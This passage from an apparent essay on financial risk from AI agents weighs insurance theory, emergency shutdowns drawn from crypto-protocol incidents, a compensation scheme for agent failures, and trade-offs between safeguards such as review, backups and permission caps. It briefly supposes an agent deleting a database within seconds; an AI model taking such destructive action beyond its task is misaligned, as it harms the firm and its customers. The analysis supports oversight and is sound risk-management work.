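Kenneth Arrow reached a similar result in 1963 for anyone who dislikes risk and maximises expected utility. If the premium depends only on the expected payout, the best policy covers all of the loss above a deductible. A firm should therefore pay for mistaken refunds itself and save its insurance budget for disasters.

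The assumption about the premium often fails for rare disasters. Insurers charge extra for extreme outcomes, and the limits on specialist AI cover are too low for a $100m loss. Arrow also showed that if the insurer is also risk-averse, the two sides should share each further dollar of loss. Sharing reduces moral hazard, because a firm with full cover above $10m has little reason to stop a $20m loss from becoming a $100m one.

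Minimising the probability of ruin, which neither result addresses, can lead a firm to buy a stranger contract. Suppose a firm with $25m in reserve faces a 1% chance each year of losing $30m and a separate 1% chance of losing $1bn. Insurance that capped the firm's share of the first loss at $25m would have an expected cost of $50,000 a year, and the same cap on the second would have an expected cost of $9.75m. A firm that wanted to reduce its probability of ruin as much as possible per dollar would insure against the smaller loss and leave the larger one uninsured, with its creditors bearing what the reserve couldn't cover.

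The comparison with review is also limited because an insurer applies the threshold after a loss, when it knows the size, while a reviewer must recognise a dangerous action beforehand. Borch's and Arrow's results support concentrating protection on the largest losses, but they don't help reviewers identify the actions that will cause them.

### What an emergency shutdown can save

There is little data on emergency shutdowns of AI agents, but crypto protocols provide a rough comparison. These are programs that hold and move users' money on a blockchain under fixed rules, and attackers can empty them in minutes. Some let a person or group pause the program or freeze an account.

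In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. They judged that an emergency intervention could in theory have helped in 601 of them, which involved $9.6bn in losses. They found interventions in 130 cases and verified the timing and result of 52. Fewer than 50 of the 601 incidents, or about 8%, accounted for roughly 80% of the losses. The value of a shutdown therefore depends mostly on whether it works in the few largest attacks.

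Elem and Talmon also report that the losses follow a power law with an exponent of 1.33, but they do not specify what the exponent describes. If the probability density falls as x^(−1.33), the chance of a loss above x falls as x^(−0.33), so the tail index is 0.33 and the mean loss is infinite. If 1.33 is the tail index, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite.

In their slides, Elem and Talmon treat the exponent as a tail index, but the margin of error on the study's companion site, *Legitimate Overrides*, fits a density exponent. The site lists the exponent as 1.33 ± 0.01. For 601 losses, the usual standard error would be about 0.01 (0.33/√601) for a density exponent and about 0.05 (1.33/√601) for a tail index.

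The losses fit neither reading well. With a tail index of 0.33, the 50 largest of the 601 losses would usually make up more than 99% of the total. With an index of 1.33, the Pareto formula gives the worst 8% of losses about 54% of the total. An index near 1.1 would give the reported 80%, with a mean that is finite but hard to estimate.

Elem and Talmon cite a goodness-of-fit test with p below 0.001 as confirming the power law, but a low p-value in this test is evidence against a power law. The exponent therefore can't show whether the mean is finite. The concentration of losses in a few dozen incidents is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on fitting a curve.

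Interventions saved about $2.5bn, or 26% of the $9.6bn, according to the companion site. It also reports that interventions within an hour prevented 82.5% of losses on average, compared with 10.9% for those after more than a day. These two percentages are unreliable because the project's sources apply them to different comparisons. *The Legitimate Intervention Framework (LIF)*, the project's collection of charts, uses them both for fast and slow interventions and for recent and early ones. A summary post on a research forum, also called *Legitimate Overrides*, gives them as the success rates for 2025 and 2024, respectively.

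The paper's own comparison is less striking. Small groups of people who could order a pause took a median of about 30 minutes to respond, and their average containment success was about 39%. Committees with emergency powers took 60 to 90 minutes and had somewhat higher containment success, 49% to 54% depending on how the researchers classified the cases. These results show that a fast response often isn't enough, but not that a slower one is better, because the groups faced different attacks.

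In November 2025, an attack hit several versions of the exchange protocol Balancer. The team could pause one version and contain the loss, but its power to pause another had expired, and the attack there succeeded. After the same attack, the blockchain company Sonic Labs froze the attacker's accounts within two hours. The freeze blocked direct transfers but not transfers by another account that had been given permission in advance, and 78.5% of the funds were lost. A firm that can stop its agents from sending payments also needs to be able to stop payments they have already authorised.

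Some losses happen too fast for any human response. In October 2026, thieves moved about $6.3bn out of the crypto exchange Binance in about 20 minutes (Martin, 2026, *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds*). A 30-minute shutdown would have come after the money had left. Binance later froze about $3bn of it. The theft was two-thirds as large as all 601 losses in the study combined.

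The loss before a shutdown is roughly the rate of loss multiplied by the time it takes to stop the agents. If a fleet of refund agents can pay out $3m an hour, a shutdown within 30 minutes limits the loss to $1.5m. If a rate limit and a spending ceiling hold the fleet to $100,000 an hour, the same shutdown limits it to $50,000. Neither the shutdown nor these limits would protect a database that an agent can delete in nine seconds.

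Elem and Talmon's cost model adds two drawbacks of having a shutdown mechanism: shutdowns disrupt the people whose activity they interrupt, and giving someone the power to stop the system creates an ongoing risk. That risk should be small for a firm's own agents, because the firm already controls them.

### Paying for harm after it happens

Compensation helps people recover from losses that other safeguards failed to prevent. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes payment rules called the Agentic Risk Standard. A third party holds the agent's fee until someone has checked the work. If the agent must handle the user's money before anyone can check the result, the user can buy cover from an underwriter, which may require the agent's provider to put up collateral. If the job fails in a way the contract covers, the user is repaid from any collateral and by the underwriter.

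One simulation covered 5,000 transactions with an average failure rate of 15%. When the underwriter knew the true risks and charged only the expected cost, 45% of users bought cover and users' losses fell by 61%. When it charged double that, only 13% bought cover and losses fell by 24%. The underwriter lost money at the lowest price but made money with a markup of 10% or more.

These loss figures exclude the premiums that users paid, so the percentages overstate users' gains. The simulation also modeled failures as independent. It therefore did not test whether the underwriter could survive a fault that made thousands of agents fail together.

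Most of the benefit came from repayment. Some providers refused to put up collateral and risky jobs did not go ahead, but this reduced the number of failures by only 12% to 23%, depending on the markup. Repayment can't make leaked medical records private again or restore the only copy of a file. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that harms such as lost privacy have no agreed price.

The simulation also shows why a popular insurance scheme may be unsound. When the underwriter failed to recognise any of the risky jobs, it charged too little, 82% of users bought cover, and their losses fell by up to 91%. But the underwriter lost about $67,000, compared with a loss of $1,400 when it estimated the risks correctly and charged no markup. Users would have stayed well protected only as long as the underwriter could pay their claims.

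### Where the targets agree and conflict

A cheap safeguard that removes a possible loss larger than the reserve is worth funding under all four targets. The clearest case is withdrawing an agent's unused permission to delete records, which costs almost nothing and lowers the average loss, the chance of ruin, the ES and the largest possible loss. Cheap backups and short delays before deletion often qualify too, and being able to reverse an action is valuable even to a firm that doesn't mind risk.

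A firm minimising expected harm will also buy protection against ruin whenever that protection costs less than the average damage it prevents. It would buy a cheap check like the one Knight Capital lacked, even if the disaster were very unlikely, but not the isolated backups, which cost slightly more than the average damage they prevent.

The two targets differ most on safeguards that leave the average outcome unchanged or make it worse. A firm trying to avoid ruin may pay for reserves, insurance or a second model, while a firm minimising expected harm would count these only as costs. The second firm would fund a check on small refunds because it saves money every year, but the check does nothing to prevent ruin. Tight permission caps cause the most disagreement when they stop agents from doing valuable work.

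Buying the agreed safeguards first can reduce the conflict between the two targets. With a budget of $1m, the firm in the example had to choose between a second check on refunds and isolated backups. If it can identify the dangerous 1% of actions, it can buy targeted review for $100,000 and the refund check for $300,000. Its expected loss falls to $0.6m a year, or $1m including the cost of both safeguards, compared with $1.8m for the refund check alone. Its chance of ruin falls to 0.1% a year.

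Adding the backups would then prevent an average of only $90,000 of direct damage a year, so they would pay for themselves only if ruin cost the firm more than $860m on top of the $100m of direct damage. A firm that limits its yearly chance of ruin to 0.5% could skip the backups, but a firm that caps its exposure at $25m would have to buy them or stop its agents from changing the records.

If the filter flagged only half of the dangerous actions, the chance of ruin would be 0.55%, above the 0.5% limit. The backups would then pay for themselves if ruin cost more than about $83m beyond the direct damage. Whether to buy them therefore depends heavily on how well the filter works, which the firm can test with planted cases but not with real disasters.
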